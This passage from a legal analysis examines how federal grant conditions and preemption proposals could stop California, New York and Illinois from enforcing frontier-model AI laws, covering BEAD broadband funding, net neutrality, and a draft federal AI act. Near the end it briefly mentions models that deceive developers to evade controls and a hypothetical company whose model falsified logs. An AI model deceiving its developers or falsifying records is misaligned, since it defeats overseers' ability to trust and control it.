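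Other parts of the statute support him. NTIA may take back a grant if a state performs poorly, spends wastefully or fraudulently, or breaks the rules for distributing money to the companies that build the networks. Having an unrelated state law is not one of these grounds, although the provision does preserve the agency's "other authority under applicable law". States must also make sure that those companies can comply with "all applicable Federal, State, and local laws", so Congress assumed that state law would continue to apply alongside the program.

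States can also point to the approval of the final proposals in August, because NTIA "shall make available" the remainder of a state's allocation once it approves one. The government can reply that it approved only construction and left other spending for later. That might justify a delay, but it does not explain how an AI law could be a reason to reject a later request for laptops.

The government's theory fits frontier-model laws especially badly. None of the three laws keeps a model off the market, and a farmer in Illinois can use the same chatbots as a farmer in Indiana. NTIA would have a better argument against a state power to shut models down, which Newsom's administration proposed in November, because the state could use it to take an AI service away from broadband customers.

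### The major questions argument

Even if a court found the statute unclear, the states could invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to show clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. McGrail argues that NTIA would be using a few general words in a broadband law to intervene in a national dispute over AI. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposal to link broadband money to state AI laws, and NTIA would be imposing something close to it.

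The government's best reply is that NTIA would be offering money a state could refuse, not regulating anyone, and courts have applied the major questions doctrine mainly to regulation. This reply is much weaker after *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), in which the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the cancellation of student debt and rejected an exception for government benefits. The government could still point out that the debt plan would have cost about $430 billion, some 20 times the leftover BEAD money. The states would have to persuade a court to consider the importance of AI policy as well as the size of the grant. They may not need the doctrine, since the ordinary reading of the statute already favors them.

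### Clear notice

States joined BEAD well before Trump proposed an AI condition. They applied under a 2021 statute that does not mention AI, and some based their spending plans on approvals that NTIA later withdrew.

The government can use Ginsburg's argument from the Medicaid case that a state needs to know a condition when it receives the money, not when the program begins. NTIA would publish its notice before releasing the leftover funds. The Commerce list would also resolve the vagueness of "onerous" by naming the laws at issue.

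But the Constitution requires more than a clear notice from NTIA. As McGrail explains, a state must be able to find the condition in the statute, or in rules that the statute clearly authorizes. The notice argument therefore depends mostly on the same question as before, whether Congress gave NTIA the power to impose the condition.

### Is AI safety related to broadband?

The order directs NTIA to explain how "a fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens broadband construction and AI applications that need fast networks. The government could give the example of a small company that sells an AI tool for diagnosing crop disease. If every state had different rules, the company might sell in only a few of them. Farmers elsewhere would have less reason to subscribe to broadband, and a rural provider with too few customers might struggle to maintain its network. In *Dole*, the Supreme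 Court accepted a link between drinking ages and highway safety, and a court might accept this link too.

The crop company example works much better for some AI laws than for others. The company would not be a large frontier developer, so it would not have to write a safety framework in California, New York or Illinois. The companies that do have those duties sell nationwide, and the three laws are similar enough to add little fragmentation. To defend a condition aimed at SB 53, NTIA would have to show that publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident reduces demand for rural internet service.

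A state could argue that its AI law helps the program. The BEAD statute requires companies building the networks to manage cybersecurity risks, and the frontier-model laws cover AI-enabled cyberattacks that could disable those networks. The condition would also take away money for devices and training, which bring people online. NTIA would be directly reducing broadband use to prevent a much more speculative reduction from state AI law.

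McGrail expects relatedness to matter little, because a judge who accepts the government's account of BEAD's purposes will probably also accept that the condition is related to them. That is likely if the condition covers all AI laws. But if it named only frontier-model laws, a judge could accept that AI in general drives demand for broadband and still find that incident reports have no connection to broadband.

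### How much money the three states could lose

The government's position is strongest on coercion. The table compares what the states could lose with the two Supreme Court cases.

| | Money at stake | Annual budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | About $0.46 billion | $321 billion | 0.14% |
| New York | At most $0.66 billion | $254 billion | 0.26% at most |
| Illinois | At most $1.04 billion | $55 billion (general funds only) | 1.9% at most |
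| *Dole*, South Dakota's highway money | 5% of certain highway funds | | Less than 0.5% |
| *NFIB*, Medicaid | All federal Medicaid funds | | More than 10% |

California's figure is its $1.86 billion allocation minus the $1.4 billion it accepted for construction. For New York and Illinois, the table uses the whole BEAD allocation, which is more than either could have left over. If each had about half left over, the national average, their shares would fall to 0.13% and 0.9%. The budgets are the ones enacted for the 2025–26 fiscal year. California's excludes federal money, and Illinois's excludes both federal money and many state funds. Both shares would be lower if measured against the state's whole budget, as Roberts did.

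On these numbers, California and New York would lose a smaller share than South Dakota risked over its drinking age. Illinois could lose a larger share than South Dakota risked, but one still far below the Medicaid level. The BEAD money is a single payment, while highway and Medicaid funds arrive every year. Even the highest Illinois figure is under 0.5% a year when spread over the four years the statute generally gives companies to build and start service.

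Other states depend more on the program. McGrail estimates that West Virginia's leftover funds equal about 2.8% of its $20.4 billion budget, and that the most exposed states would lose 2% to 3%. A poor rural state considering its first frontier-model law would therefore face much greater pressure than California, but a court probably still would not call it coercion.

The states can still win the case if they lose this argument. If the BEAD statute does not let NTIA consider AI laws, the agency would be acting unlawfully by withholding $460 million, or any smaller amount, from California because of those laws.

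### Getting into court

The BEAD statute's limits on lawsuits are the biggest problem for the states. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., may review NTIA's decisions under the program, so a coalition of attorneys general probably could not challenge a BEAD condition before a judge in Rhode Island. The Washington court must uphold a decision unless it involved corruption, fraud, bias or similar misconduct, and the government would argue that this rule applies even if NTIA misread the law. The statute also exempts the program from the Administrative Procedure Act, which states used to defeat many of the immigration conditions.

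States could argue that a condition Congress never authorized is not a decision made "under this section", so the limits do not apply. But in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court stressed that suits of this kind are available only in narrow circumstances. States could also challenge the Commerce list, which the order bases on a different statute. But the list alone takes no money from anyone, so a judge might call the suit premature.

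The states' best route is probably a constitutional claim, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring such claims entirely. The states would have to word it carefully, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Claiming that they had no clear notice would be safer than claiming generally that NTIA lacked authority, because the notice rule comes from the spending power itself. The notice argument adds little to the states' case on the merits, but it could get them a hearing.

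McGrail argues that the government's reading, which would shield every NTIA decision from review, would mean Congress gave a broadband agency wide power over national AI policy and prevented courts from checking it. Congress seems very unlikely to have done that in a law about internet connections. The states would probably win if a judge reached the merits, but it is much less certain that a judge can reach them.

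### The threat to other grants

Section 5(b) of the order covers all discretionary grants, which involve far more money than BEAD. There is still no public sign that an agency has used the provision, and according to Levy, the White House gave no indication in June that it had withheld money over a state AI law.

By Bullock's figures, discretionary grants to state and local governments exceed $250 billion a year. New York has about 6% of the country's population, so a split by population would bring roughly $15 billion to the state and its local governments. That is about 6% of the state budget, far above the share at stake in *Dole* and more than half the share at stake in *NFIB*. If every agency imposed the condition together and a court added up the losses, New York would have a serious coercion argument.

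But most of those agencies' grant statutes do not authorize them to impose an AI condition. If only a tenth of the money could lawfully carry one, New York would have about $1.5 billion at risk, or 0.6% of its budget, and its coercion argument would be weak again. Adding up the grants therefore helps states most when many agencies have exceeded their authority, but states can usually defeat those conditions without proving coercion. The combined total would matter more if Congress authorized the condition across many programs at once.

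### Have legislators changed course?

The best evidence comes from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Brennen (2026), who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy. By July 1, 2026, states had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed.

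The legislative calendar could also help explain the ten missing states. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could account for up to four of them. Another ten legislatures were still in session when Brennen counted. Party made little difference, although Republican states might be expected to be more responsive to Trump. About 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

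If BEAD money were deterring legislators, states with more of it should have passed fewer AI laws. In July, states that had enacted an AI law had an average allocation of $742 million, compared with $921 million for the others. Much of the difference comes from California, which had not yet acted but has since passed SB 813 and AB 1405. Moving California to the group with AI laws changes the averages to $780 million and $874 million (Brennen's article reverses these two figures). The remaining gap is small, and large rural states may differ from others in ways unrelated to federal pressure.

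Legislators also turned toward child safety and data centers, which the order's plan for federal legislation would leave to the states. Brennen suggests that this may have encouraged them, but he notes that both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. Legislators introduced more AI bills than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose policy director spoke to Levy.

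The clearest evidence of deterrence is anecdotal. In April, some Missouri lawmakers hesitated over an AI bill because they feared losing $900 million in broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The order they were responding to had not yet produced a condition. A California legislator had earlier withdrawn a bill on affordable internet plans, unrelated to AI, because she believed it endangered the state's $1.86 billion allocation, as Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground* reported. Experts told the outlet that Roth, whose threat prompted the withdrawal, appeared to have misrepresented her own authority.

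States with a good legal case may also decide not to pursue it. Blair Levin, a policy analyst at New Street Research, told Fierce Network that some might choose not to fight so that they could get their money sooner. If a state needs the money in 2027 to train people to use its new networks, winning a lawsuit in 2029 would be of little help.

New York and Illinois enacted their frontier-model laws anyway. Hochul and Pritzker both signed after Trump issued the order, while their states' leftover money was still undecided. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican support, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the funding threat, telling Levy that "we're pretty independent". Other states introduced similar bills in 2026 but did not pass them, and Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections. The available evidence does not show whether federal money influenced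 those decisions.

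## California's net neutrality law and the broadband grant terms

NTIA has not attached an AI condition to BEAD broadband grants, but in November 2025 it made a promise not to enforce state net neutrality laws a term of the grants. Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms, without blocking or slowing some websites or selling faster delivery to others. California has had a net neutrality law since 2018. Federal officials and broadband companies had already tried to defeat it in court by arguing that federal law preempted it, and lost. In November 2026, California accepted the grant while disputing the term.

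### The 2018 law

The FCC adopted national net neutrality rules in 2015 and voted to repeal them in December 2017, during Trump's first term. In response, California state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, wrote SB 822, which Governor Jerry Brown signed on September 30, 2018. The law bars internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful content and from charging websites for priority. It also restricts zero-rating, in which a provider exempts chosen apps from a customer's data cap. For example, a provider may not exempt its own video service while counting a competitor's videos against the cap.

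The Justice Department sued on the day Brown signed, and broadband trade groups sued within days. California agreed not to enforce the law until a court had ruled on the FCC's repeal, and could not enforce it until 2021. Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick, who supports the law, writes in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (2026) that AT&T and Verizon then promptly stopped exempting their own video apps. She argues that the law works mostly through the threat of enforcement. If she is right, a promise not to enforce it would do nearly as much damage as repeal.

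### Why preemption failed

When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, it also barred any state or local measure that would reimpose them or regulate broadband more strictly than the FCC did. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of the repeal but struck down this blanket preemption.

The decision depended on how the FCC had classified broadband. The Communications Act gives the agency extensive power over "telecommunications services", such as telephone lines, and far less over "information services". To repeal the 2015 rules, the FCC had reclassified broadband from a telecommunications service to an information service. The court held that, by doing so, the agency had given up the power it would have needed to preempt state rules. A federal policy of deregulation was not enough, because an agency needs authority from Congress to preempt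 state law.

Judge Stephen Williams dissented on this point. He reasoned that Congress had let the FCC choose the lighter category, and that the choice would mean little if every state could then regulate the same networks heavily. This is a real problem because internet traffic constantly crosses state lines. But the majority did not rule out all preemption. The FCC could still try to show that a particular state rule conflicted with federal law, and Congress could preempt state rules itself.

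The trade groups argued such a conflict in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), telling the Ninth Circuit that SB 822 undermined the FCC's policy of light regulation and that only the federal government could regulate interstate communications. The court refused to suspend the law while the case went on. It reasoned that state rules could not conflict with federal regulation that the FCC no longer had the power to impose, and that Congress had left states some role in regulating communications. The trade groups dropped the case a few months later. The Justice Department had already abandoned its own suit in 2021, after President Biden took office.

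New York went further than California with a 2021 law that requires larger broadband providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for $15 a month or a faster one for $20. The Second Circuit upheld the law 2–1 in *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), again because the FCC had classified broadband as a service whose prices the agency could not set. The dissenting judge, Richard Sullivan, thought Congress had left the regulation of interstate communications rates to the federal government alone. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the law took effect in January 2025.

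The three rulings support the principle that an agency generally cannot forbid states to regulate a subject it says it has no power to regulate itself. But Congress can give an agency the power to decide that a subject should go unregulated, as it has done for telephone services. If the FCC lifts certain federal requirements on a phone company, a state may not enforce them in its place. Whether states may regulate therefore depends on the power Congress granted the agency, and the absence of federal rules alone does not settle it.

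In January 2025 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, struck down the Biden administration's attempt to restore the national rules, holding that the Communications Act itself makes broadband an information service. Companies wanted that ruling, but it also made the states' position safer because the FCC can no longer regain its power to preempt state laws by reclassifying broadband.

### What the grant terms require

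By 2025 the industry was also seeking exemptions from state laws through federal grant terms. ACA Connects, the association that had lost in California, asked NTIA to specify that companies in the BEAD program were exempt from state affordability laws. It later thanked the agency for "holding the line against harmful rate regulations", as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA: States Can't Enforce Rate Laws on BEAD Participants* reported.

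The exemption is in section 50 of NTIA's *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), usually called Condition 50. A state that takes the grant must commit not to enforce any rule that "directly or indirectly regulates the rates, terms, and conditions" of broadband service against a company that receives BEAD money. The commitment also covers net neutrality rules, open-access rules (which make a company share its network) and other "utility-style" rules. Net neutrality rules are defined to include bans on blocking, slowing traffic and paid priority, so the
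definition plainly includes SB 822.

The promise protects the company and its affiliates everywhere they provide service in the state, not only on the funded networks. If AT&T takes BEAD money to run fiber to a few thousand rural homes, California cannot enforce SB 822 against AT&T in Los Angeles. The promise also covers any law, whenever passed, so a legislature cannot avoid it by passing a new law.

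The promise lasts as long as the company has any BEAD subgrant in its construction period or its "federal interest period". For network projects, the latter lasts until ten years after the end of the year in which the state closes out the subgrant. A company that signed in late 2026, took four years to build and had its subgrant closed out in 2030 would be free of the state's rules until December 31, 2040, which is the source of the 14 years in most press accounts. A company whose subgrant was closed out in 2028 would lose its protection two years earlier, unless it had another subgrant still in either period.

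NTIA also arranged for companies to enforce the promise themselves. The state must copy a prescribed paragraph into its agreement with each funded company, which gives the company a contractual right to object if the state tries to enforce a covered rule. *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), NTIA's guide for companies, tells them not to sign agreements that omit or change the paragraph, and to report an omission to a federal officer. It warns that an omission puts both the company's subgrant and the state's award at risk. Even if a later administration told NTIA to drop Condition 50, Comcast or AT&T could still argue that California had made the promise to them.

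### NTIA's case for the condition

The BEAD statute allows NTIA to issue guidance needed to ensure that projects go ahead in a "timely and effective manner". NTIA argues that net neutrality and price rules raise companies' costs and discourage investment, making expensive rural projects less viable. It cites a study of OECD countries that found net neutrality rules had a strong negative effect on fiber investment. NTIA defends the terms' statewide reach by reasoning that a company weakened by regulation in cities is more likely to default on its rural projects, or may raise prices for everyone to cover the cost.

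This is a better argument than the ones agencies made for the immigration conditions. In *County of King*, the Ninth Circuit read a similar phrase, "effective and efficient", as covering terms that help a program work, and a rule about broadband companies' revenue could fit that description. The weak point is the link between a rural project and the companies' business elsewhere in the state. On this reasoning, nearly anything that costs Comcast money in San Francisco, including the state's minimum wage, could threaten a project in Modoc County.

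NTIA also argues that because the statute does not authorize it to regulate broadband rates, letting states do so would contradict Congress's intent. But that provision limits NTIA, not the states. In *Mozilla*, the court rejected a similar argument from the FCC, which had claimed it could ban state rules even though it lacked regulatory power of its own. *Mozilla* binds the federal trial court in Washington, the only court that may review NTIA's decisions on BEAD. A judge there could distinguish the case, because a grant condition takes effect with a state's consent and preemption does not. Congress also required every company that takes BEAD money to offer a low-cost plan, which suggests it did not see affordability rules as a threat to the program.

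Coercion would be California's weakest argument. The whole award equals 0.44% of a $321 billion state budget, and the yearly share is smaller because the money is spread over several years. The Supreme Court upheld the drinking-age condition when a similar share was at stake.

### California takes the money

*Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that NTIA offered California $1.42 billion on August 31, 2026, and that Governor Newsom had until November 1 to accept. The money would connect 270,571 homes and businesses (Fierce Network, 2026). About 69% of it would go to Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon's satellite service and SpaceX's Starlink. Van Schewick calculated that Condition 50 would therefore shield three of the state's four major home-internet providers and two of its three major wireless carriers.

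NTIA's position on rate regulation affected California well before the offer, when Condition 50 did not yet exist. Community Networks' *Whodunit Brewing in California* recounts that State Assemblymember Tasha Boerner withdrew a bill on affordable internet plans in 2025 after a call in which, she said, NTIA confirmed that "explicit or implicit rate regulation" would disqualify a state.

*Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith, 2026) reports that consumer advocates urged Newsom to turn the money down. They warned that the state would lose its power over prices and service in emergencies, as well as net neutrality. One law at risk stops mobile companies from slowing firefighters' connections during disasters, as Verizon did to a Santa Clara County crew during a 2018 wildfire. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) cites an estimate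 by the advocacy group Public Knowledge that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040.

That estimate is 11 times the grant, and it comes from an opponent of the condition. Van Schewick's figures allow a rough check. When California approved Verizon's purchase of Frontier, it made Verizon offer a $20 plan that saves eligible households up to $30 a month. For discounts of that size alone to total $16 billion, about 3.2 million households would have to save the full $30 a month for 14 years. An estimated 5.8 million households qualify, but take-up that high seems unlikely. The real cost is probably well below the maximum, though even a tenth of the maximum would exceed the grant.

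Van Schewick instead recommended challenging Condition 50 in court before accepting. The 20 states in the transport case had taken this approach in 2025 and won, but BEAD's limits on lawsuits would have made California's case harder to bring, and the state had only two months before the deadline.

California accepted instead, the last state to do so. On November 2 its Public Utilities Commission, which runs the program for the state, sent a letter of acceptance in which it reserved the right to challenge the terms. According to the Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026), the commission maintained that it could not waive duties that state law imposes on it and had no power to bind other California enforcement authorities. It would sign agreements with the companies only once the two sides had resolved their disagreements. According to Neenan, the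 state wanted to keep enforcing its net neutrality law and its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which oblige a phone company to serve anyone in its territory who asks.

NTIA answered the next day that the award's terms "constitute the entire agreement" and that the letter changed nothing. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the administration was giving little weight to the state's concerns. There has been no public sign since then that either side has sued or that NTIA has tried to take the money back.

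The letter probably protects California less than it appears to. The Dispute Index cites van Schewick's view that it preserves the state's legal arguments but does not alter the terms. If California spends the money after NTIA has rejected its reservations, a court could well conclude that the state accepted NTIA's version of the terms. California could still argue that Condition 50 was void from the start because Congress never authorized it, and a state's signature cannot give an agency powers that Congress withheld. The argument about other enforcement authorities is harder to predict. The prescribed paragraph makes a promise on behalf of the state and "any agency, instrumentality, or subdivision thereof", which seems to include the attorney general, but California law determines whether the commission could make that promise for the attorney general.

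The commission will have to decide whether to include the prescribed paragraph when it signs its first agreement with a company. Including it gives the company a contract right against the state, while omitting it gives NTIA grounds to act against the award. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor may have to make that choice.

### From net neutrality to frontier models

SB 822 survived preemption challenges from a federal agency, the Justice Department and industry, but California may now have promised in a grant contract not to enforce it against most of its large providers. The FCC needed regulatory power from Congress to preempt the law, while NTIA needed authority to set a grant condition and the signature of a state that wanted the money. New York is in a similar position. It accepted its BEAD award before California did, so on NTIA's reading it may no longer enforce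 its price law against companies with BEAD projects, even though the state won its case in the Second Circuit.

California, New York and Illinois could lose the use of their frontier-model laws in the same way, without repealing anything. Legislators would not need to vote. Van Schewick notes that the decision on Condition 50 belonged to California's governor, and a governor could presumably make a similar promise about SB 53. A clause worded like Condition 50 would also cover future statutes, so it could stop California from enforcing the shutdown powers and testing standards that Newsom's administration proposed in November 2026. Fourteen years would be a very long time for a promise about AI, given that the legislators who wrote SB 53 expected its definitions to need review every year.

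SB 53 does not regulate the rates, terms or conditions of broadband service, so Condition 50 does not apply to it, even for a company such as Amazon that both builds networks and trains AI models. NTIA would have to write a new condition to cover SB 53, and that condition would be harder to defend. Condition 50 regulates broadband companies in a program that pays them to build networks. A judge might think it goes too far, but could hardly call it unrelated to the grant. A safety framework published by OpenAI has no comparable connection to building broadband networks.

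An AI condition would also be harder to enforce than Condition 50. The companies that benefit from Condition 50 sign agreements with the state, so each can defend its own exemption. Most frontier developers will never sign a BEAD agreement, so only the federal government could enforce the state's promise unless NTIA wrote a right for developers into the state's award. The federal government would also be offering less money, since California accepted Condition 50 for $1.42 billion in construction funds and an AI condition would cover only the state's leftover funds, about $0.44 billion.

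Net neutrality laws and frontier-model laws differ most in how many states have to enforce them. If California stops enforcing SB 822, no other state's law can protect its residents, because New York cannot order Comcast to treat traffic equally in Fresno. Much of the benefit of a frontier-model law reaches people in other states, because OpenAI cannot publish its safety framework for readers in New York alone. If California took federal money and suspended SB 53 after the New York and Illinois laws had come into force, developers would still have to publish transparency reports under New York law, and Californians could read them. The federal government would need all three states to promise not to enforce their laws to end the publication duty.

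Some duties have no such backup. Incident reports are confidential and go only to the states that require them, so California's emergency office would no longer be entitled to receive them. Illinois is the only state that mandates an audit, so its signature alone could suspend that requirement nationwide.

Because the laws overlap, each state also has a reason to take the grant and stop enforcing its own. California could rely on New York to keep the frameworks public, and New York could rely on Illinois. The last state still enforcing its law would have the strongest reason to refuse the grant, because no other state would be keeping the frameworks public.

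## Proposals in Congress to bar state AI laws

A grant condition needs each state's agreement, but a federal statute could at once stop California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their frontier-model laws. Members of Congress and the White House have proposed several such statutes since May 2025, but Congress has enacted none. The first proposals would have removed state AI rules without replacing them, but the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would move most of SB 53's duties into federal law.

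### How courts read a preemption clause

Courts start with the wording of a preemption clause, and a few words can determine how much state law survives. The federal statute on employee benefits displaces state laws that "relate to" benefit plans, which the Supreme Court reads to cover any law that refers to or has a connection with such a plan. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Court held that this clause barred Vermont from requiring a company's health plan to report claims data to the state. An AI statute with the same phrase would almost certainly bar states from requiring safety incident reports.

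The federal law on junk email has much narrower wording and displaces only state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a facial test, in which a judge checks whether the state law names the forbidden subject.

Under many other clauses, judges ask what a state law does in practice. California once banned the sale of meat from pigs too sick or injured to walk, while a federal statute barred states from adding to its rules on how slaughterhouses operate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the federal statute displaced the ban because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Otherwise, a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by rewriting it as a ban on sales.

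A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force, but it may protect less than it seems to. The federal car-safety statute preserved liability under common law, which is judge-made rules such as negligence. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court nevertheless rejected a claim that Honda should have installed an airbag, because the claim conflicted with federal regulators' deliberate policy of letting carmakers choose among several restraints.

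Judges disagree about how to read an unclear preemption clause. In 2008 the Supreme Court said that when a clause has two plausible readings, courts should ordinarily prefer the one that leaves state law in place. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, it declined to apply any such presumption to an express preemption clause. The Ninth Circuit, which would probably hear a dispute over SB 53, has followed the later ruling, so California cannot assume that courts would read unclear wording in its favor.

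### The ten-year moratorium and its broadband version

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing their laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. The ban covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or otherwise "regulate" these technologies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and rules that treated AI like comparable technologies. The bill would have imposed no new federal duties on developers. Had the ban become law, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

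The Senate took up the bill through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a grant condition. His version added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure, and a state that took the money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Critics, including the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, warned that the wording could also endanger money states already expected from the program.

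Shortly before the vote, Cruz agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to cut the period to five years and exempt state laws on subjects such as child safety, provided they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

That vote is weaker evidence of opposition than it looks. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposes a moratorium, argues that the measure failed because of how its sponsors drafted it to fit the reconciliation rules, and warns against concluding that almost every senator supports state AI laws. Cruz himself voted to remove the text after the deal collapsed.

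The broadband version would have been much harder to challenge than the BEAD condition in the December 2025 order, because Congress would have written it and states could not have argued that NTIA lacked authority. The link between AI infrastructure and AI regulation is also at least as close as the one between highways and drinking ages. A state with a frontier-model law would have had clear notice, since no exception came close to covering that law. A state with a child-safety law would have had a stronger objection about notice, because it could not have known in advance which burdens were "undue".

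Whether the condition was coercive would have depended on how much money it covered. If the new $500 million had been divided in proportion to states' BEAD allocations, California would have risked about $22 million, or 0.007% of its budget. The condition would then very likely have been lawful, and California could easily have refused the money. If the condition had covered entire BEAD allocations, California would have risked $1.86 billion, or about 0.6% of its budget, and West Virginia about $1.2 billion, or nearly 6%. Those states could have argued that Congress was threatening existing funding to force a new policy on them, though even West Virginia's share is below the Medicaid level.

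### The defense bill and the White House framework

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defense bill, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trump supported him, writing that "We MUST have one Federal Standard". Scalise had not yet released any text, and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the idea a "poison pill". Congress declined to enact the ban, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), and Trump signed his executive order in December.

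LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, written during the defense-bill fight, predicted that any later moratorium would need to be paired with substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance of passing. The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026, offered little such policy. It recommended that Congress displace unduly burdensome state AI laws and bar states from regulating AI development at all, on the ground that development is inherently interstate. It also recommended barring states from penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully.

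The framework would have left states their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. It had no end date and would not have required frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents or undergo audits. The framework was only a set of recommendations, so it did not displace any state law, but its proposal to reserve regulation of AI development for the federal government reappeared in June in a bill with a Democratic sponsor.

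| Proposal | State laws covered | Length | Federal safety duties for frontier developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | 10 years | None | Passed the House; the Senate rewrote it |
| Senate broadband version, June 2025 | Similar laws, in states that took the money | 10 years, later 5 | None | Removed, 99–1 |
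| Defense bill, November 2025 | No text released when Scalise announced it | Unspecified | Unspecified | Not enacted |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Unduly burdensome laws and any regulation of AI development | No end date | None | Recommendations only |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | 3 years | Frameworks, reports and audits | Not enacted |

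### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on June 4, 2026. It would bar states from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bar would end three years after enactment.

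The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning, and evaluating whether the model meets safety or capability thresholds for release. It preserves laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and state laws on what happens once a model is in use.

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have little to guide them. Bullock considers the phrase narrower than "relating to" but expects judges to apply a functional test, as they did in the slaughterhouse case. Under that test, a state law would be preempted if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train a model, even if the law was nominally about deployment.

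### SB 53 under the three-year bar

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill would "federalize". Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that SB 315 would survive, which is hard to reconcile with Trahan's list. A court would rely on the statute's wording to decide what is preempted, and that wording leaves some of SB 53's duties more exposed to preemption than others.

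| SB 53 duty | Would the bar displace it? | Closest federal duty in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Very likely | Much the same, with federal minimum quality standards |
| Transparency report | Probably, at least the risk summaries | Much the same |
| Incident reports | Yes before deployment, perhaps not after | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Depends on whether internal use counts as deployment | Confidential reports on the same risks |
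| Whistleblower protection | Possibly not | Narrower protection |

The framework duty is the easiest to classify. A framework mostly covers how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it, and the draft defines development in almost the same words.

California could argue that the transparency report regulates the release of a product, which the draft leaves to the states. Developers would answer that a company cannot publish a summary of its risk assessments without making the assessments first, so the state would be regulating development through a condition on release. Developers would probably win on the risk summaries. The requirement to list supported languages and intended uses is closer to a product labeling rule and might remain enforceable.

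For incident reports, it matters whether the incident happens before or after deployment. The theft of an unreleased model's weights happens before, and the use of a released model to help build a weapon happens after. The falsified logs at Larkfield, the invented company, could count as either, because its engineers were using the model for coding but no customer had it. The draft's own disclosure rules cover "both internal and external deployment decisions", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. California could therefore argue that Larkfield had already deployed the model internally and still owed the state a report.

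SB 53's whistleblower section regulates how a company treats its staff, which is only indirectly related to training or testing a model. A court could still treat it as part of a state scheme to regulate model development. California's general whistleblower law would survive either way because it applies to every employer.

The bar would clearly block two safety proposals that Newsom's administration issued in November, state-mandated testing during training and a cap on recursive self-improvement. But California would have a good argument for keeping the proposed power to order the shutdown of a model already on the market, because such an order regulates the model's use. Oddly, states would lose the disclosure duties that companies can satisfy with similar filings everywhere, yet might keep the shutdown power, which most affects people in other states.

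### What developers would owe instead

The draft's disclosure duties closely follow the state laws, including their thresholds for training compute and large developers' revenue. Unlike those laws, the draft would exempt frontier developers with revenue of $50 million or less. A lab with billions from investors and no product could train a frontier model without having to file any federal report, and for three years the states could not fill most of that gap.

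The federal definition of a critical safety incident is broader than the states' because it does not require actual harm, but narrower because it omits models that deceive their developers to get around controls, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The federal rule would therefore probably have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover. Larkfield's falsified logs might go unreported unless a court treated them as another kind of incident, such as a loss of control.

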